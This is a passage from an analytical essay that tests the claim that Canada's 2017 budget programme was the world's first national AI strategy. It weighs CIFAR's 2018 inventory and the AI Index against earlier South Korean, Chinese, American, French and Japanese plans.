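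Later sources repeat the claim without adding new evidence. CIFAR's programme page, *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*, which has news up to December 2025, calls the strategy "the first national AI strategy in the world", and *AICan*, CIFAR's page about the programme's impact, uses nearly the same words as a heading. In the trade press, Global Government Forum's *AI strategies across the Five Eyes nations* says Canada "can boast" of having been the first country to publish a strategy.

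The AI Index no longer makes the claim in its section on national strategies. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), that section names no first country and gives no total, whereas the 2021 edition counted 32 countries with published strategies. It instead has a map based on data from the consultancy Oxford Insights, which can't settle who was first because its earliest year is 2019, two years after Canada's budget. The omission isn't a retraction, as the editors were writing about the spread of strategies to poorer countries and had no particular reason to mention 2017.

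Academic writers have softened the claim more than they have contested it. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study of how Canadians might judge the government's new strategy, dates "the first national AI strategies" to 2017 and includes Canada's among them. The plural allows for China, Japan and France, but the date excludes anything from 2016. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) uses an inventory of 74 national strategies that counts each update separately. This suits its comparison of policies but is little help in deciding which country was first. Academic arguments that another country was first are hard to find.

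### CIFAR's definition

The 2018 inventory is the best test of the claim because Dutton set out the rules for inclusion. Dutton defined an AI strategy as "a set of coordinated government policies" with the clear objective of maximising the potential benefits of AI for the economy and society and minimising its potential costs, and called "coordinated" the key word. This definition excludes broad innovation or digital plans that include AI without focusing on it, such as Brazil's E-Digital Strategy. A stand-alone measure with no wider strategy behind it does not count either. Dutton's example is Nigeria, whose government had said it would set up an agency to research robotics and AI.

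Dutton accepted a website, a white paper, a task force's report or a budget announcement as a strategy. Of the 18 that qualified by November 2018, nine were funded strategies, which included specific policies and money when governments first announced them. The other nine were guiding documents, which had no money at first and set out objectives for later policy. Some of these came from outside task forces, and the governments had not committed to carrying out their recommendations.

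Canada's programme easily meets the requirement on form, since budget announcements count, but it less clearly meets the definition itself. It was coordinated in a modest sense, because the chairs, institutes and training were parts of one plan under one organisation. A sceptic could reply that a single grant to a single body looks more like Nigeria's agency than like a set of policies. It would be unfair to press this objection too far, though, because the budget plan was also meant to connect centres in three provinces.

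The second half of the definition is a bigger problem because the budget passage does not discuss the costs of AI. CIFAR added ethics and law later, but Dutton said he looked only at what each strategy contained when it was first announced. A strict reading of the definition excludes a programme that covers only research and talent.

Dutton evidently read it loosely. The inventory sorts policies into eight areas, from scientific research to inclusion. Only five of the 18 strategies touched on all eight, and seven touched on four or fewer. The inventory put Canada's strategy in a "research and talent" group with South Korea's 2018 plan. A loose reading was sensible in a field this new, and a strict one would have left a very short list. But the same loose reading then has to apply to the plans that came before Canada's.

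The inventories did not classify Australia consistently. In the June overview, Dutton wrote that Australia "does not yet have an artificial intelligence strategy", only a budget commitment of AU$29.9 million over four years. By December, Australia was listed among the nine governments with funded strategies, at less than US$25 million, which is almost certainly the same money. In the 2020 edition, Kung moved it to the list of countries still developing a strategy. Canada's programme also began as a sum in a budget, but it was counted as a strategy throughout. There were grounds for treating it differently, since it was larger and had an organisation in charge, but the line between a strategy and a spending measure was clearly a matter of judgement.

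The AI Index treated two similar programmes differently. In May 2017 Singapore launched AI Singapore, a five-year national programme worth S$150 million, or US$113 million at the AI Index's exchange rate. On the same basis, Canada's C$125 million was worth US$97 million. The AI Index dated Canada's strategy to 2017. It dated Singapore's to 2019, when the government published a document called a strategy, and mentioned the 2017 programme only in a note on funding. It defined a strategy as "a policy document", which fits its treatment of Singapore better than its treatment of Canada.

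### The plans that CIFAR left out

Dutton excluded the United States because the federal government funded AI research and removed regulatory barriers without an overarching strategy to coordinate its policies. That description was reasonable for 2018 but is less convincing for October 2016, when a White House council responsible for coordination had just published a plan for all federal AI research. The plan also covered ethics and safety, so it comes closer than Canada's budget to meeting the part of the definition about costs.

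Lack of funding can't explain why the 2016 American research plan was excluded, because half of the strategies in the inventory had none. In 2020 Kung added the American AI Initiative of February 2019 with no funding listed. *Strategic AI Governance* (2024), an academic comparison of leading countries, even lists the 2019 edition of the same research plan as the American national strategy. The better argument for leaving out the 2016 plan is that agencies could ignore it, though the same is true of most guiding documents.

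France's plan of March 2017 closely fits the description of a guiding document, and Dutton accepted documents with weaker government backing. Mexico's, for example, was a white paper that the British Embassy commissioned and two outside organisations wrote with the Mexican government's help. Dutton's overview describes the white paper as official policy that an outgoing government had not begun to carry out and whose future under the next president was unclear, which is very nearly what happened to the French plan.

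South Korea's plan of March 2016 is harder for CIFAR to exclude, because it included funding and a research centre. Covering more than AI does not seem to have disqualified a plan, so it matters less that "intelligent information" was arguably a wider subject. The 2018 inventory lists Denmark as having a funded strategy, and the only Danish plan in Dutton's overview was a digital growth strategy that covered AI, big data and connected devices together. Denmark did not publish a separate AI strategy until March 2019.

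The best defence of CIFAR's inventory is that it was meant to describe the position in November 2018, not to give a history, so it listed each country's current strategy. By then France, South Korea and China had replaced their earlier plans, while Canada was still carrying out its first. This explains most of the omissions without assuming bias. But a list of current strategies can't show which country had the first one, so the inventory doesn't support the claim that Canada did. Dutton separately acknowledged that "a strategy may have been overlooked", given how varied and fast-moving the field was.

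CIFAR could also fall back on the exact words of 2018. Canada's money was new, it was all for AI, and an organisation was ready to spend it. None of the earlier plans clearly matches that combination, as a comparison of the six countries shows:

| Plan | Date | AI as main subject | Government adoption | New money | Breadth | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, industry strategy | 17 March 2016 | Mostly; also brain science and data | Yes, science ministry | About ₩260 billion of ₩1 trillion, by one forecast | Research and industry | Research centre open by October 2016 |
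| China, three-year plan | 23 May 2016 | Yes | Yes, four national bodies | No total | Core technology, products, standards, training | Yes, according to the government |
| United States, research plan | October 2016 | Yes | Yes, White House council, but not binding | None | Research, including ethics, safety and workforce | Partial; hard to separate from existing research |
| France, France IA | 21 March 2017 | Yes | Partly; many proposals were still under study | None clearly new | Research, talent, start-ups, five industries | Little evidence; new strategy in 2018 |
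| Canada, budget programme | 22 March 2017 | Yes | Yes, as a budget proposal | C$125 million | Research and talent | Yes, mostly from 2018 |
| Japan, technology strategy | 31 March 2017 | Yes | Yes, government council | No total | Research, industry, data, training | Yes, through three existing centres |

Canada's strategy compares best with the others on funding and worst on breadth. South Korea is the most serious rival on CIFAR's own terms, although it is debatable whether a plan that relied mostly on existing money was "fully funded". Ranking Canada first therefore depends heavily on the word "fully". The AI Index's version of the claim has no such qualifier, and four of the other five plans were public before Canada's.

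### The Canadian dispute over the word "strategy"

Some Canadians write as if the country had no national AI strategy before 2026. The day after the government launched "AI for All", The Walrus published *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026). "Finally" implies that the 2017 programme did not count. But the article gives no argument for this, so the headline is weak evidence of a considered view, and one of the article's contributors, Fenwick McKelvey of Concordia University, referred to "Canada's past AI strategies".

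In the same article, Cynthia Khoo, a technology lawyer, said more bluntly that "this document is not a strategy". She was referring to the 2026 document, whose legal protections seemed to her a collection of separate measures without a coherent framework. It would be wrong to quote her against the 2017 programme, although that programme would also fail her standard because it contained no legal protections.

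Others saw the new strategy as a continuation of the 2017 one. Baxter (2026), in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* for The Canadian Press, called the new document a "long-promised updated strategy". In University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*, CIFAR's president, Stephen Toope, described his organisation as a core partner of "the Canadian AI Strategy since 2017".

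The disagreement is mostly about scope. Dutton knew in 2018 that Canada's programme left out matters such as data and privacy, but still counted it as a national strategy. A reader who thinks a national strategy must cover those matters can fairly say that Canada did not have one until 2026, years after China and Japan.

The Canadian government did not repeat the claim when it launched the new strategy. The 2026 document from ISED describes itself as "a coordinated national strategy" and does not mention the 2017 programme by name. It does, however, say that Canada "helped invent modern AI", published the world's first standard on accessible and equitable AI, and led the world on AI governance, with the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI and the Global Partnership on AI as examples.
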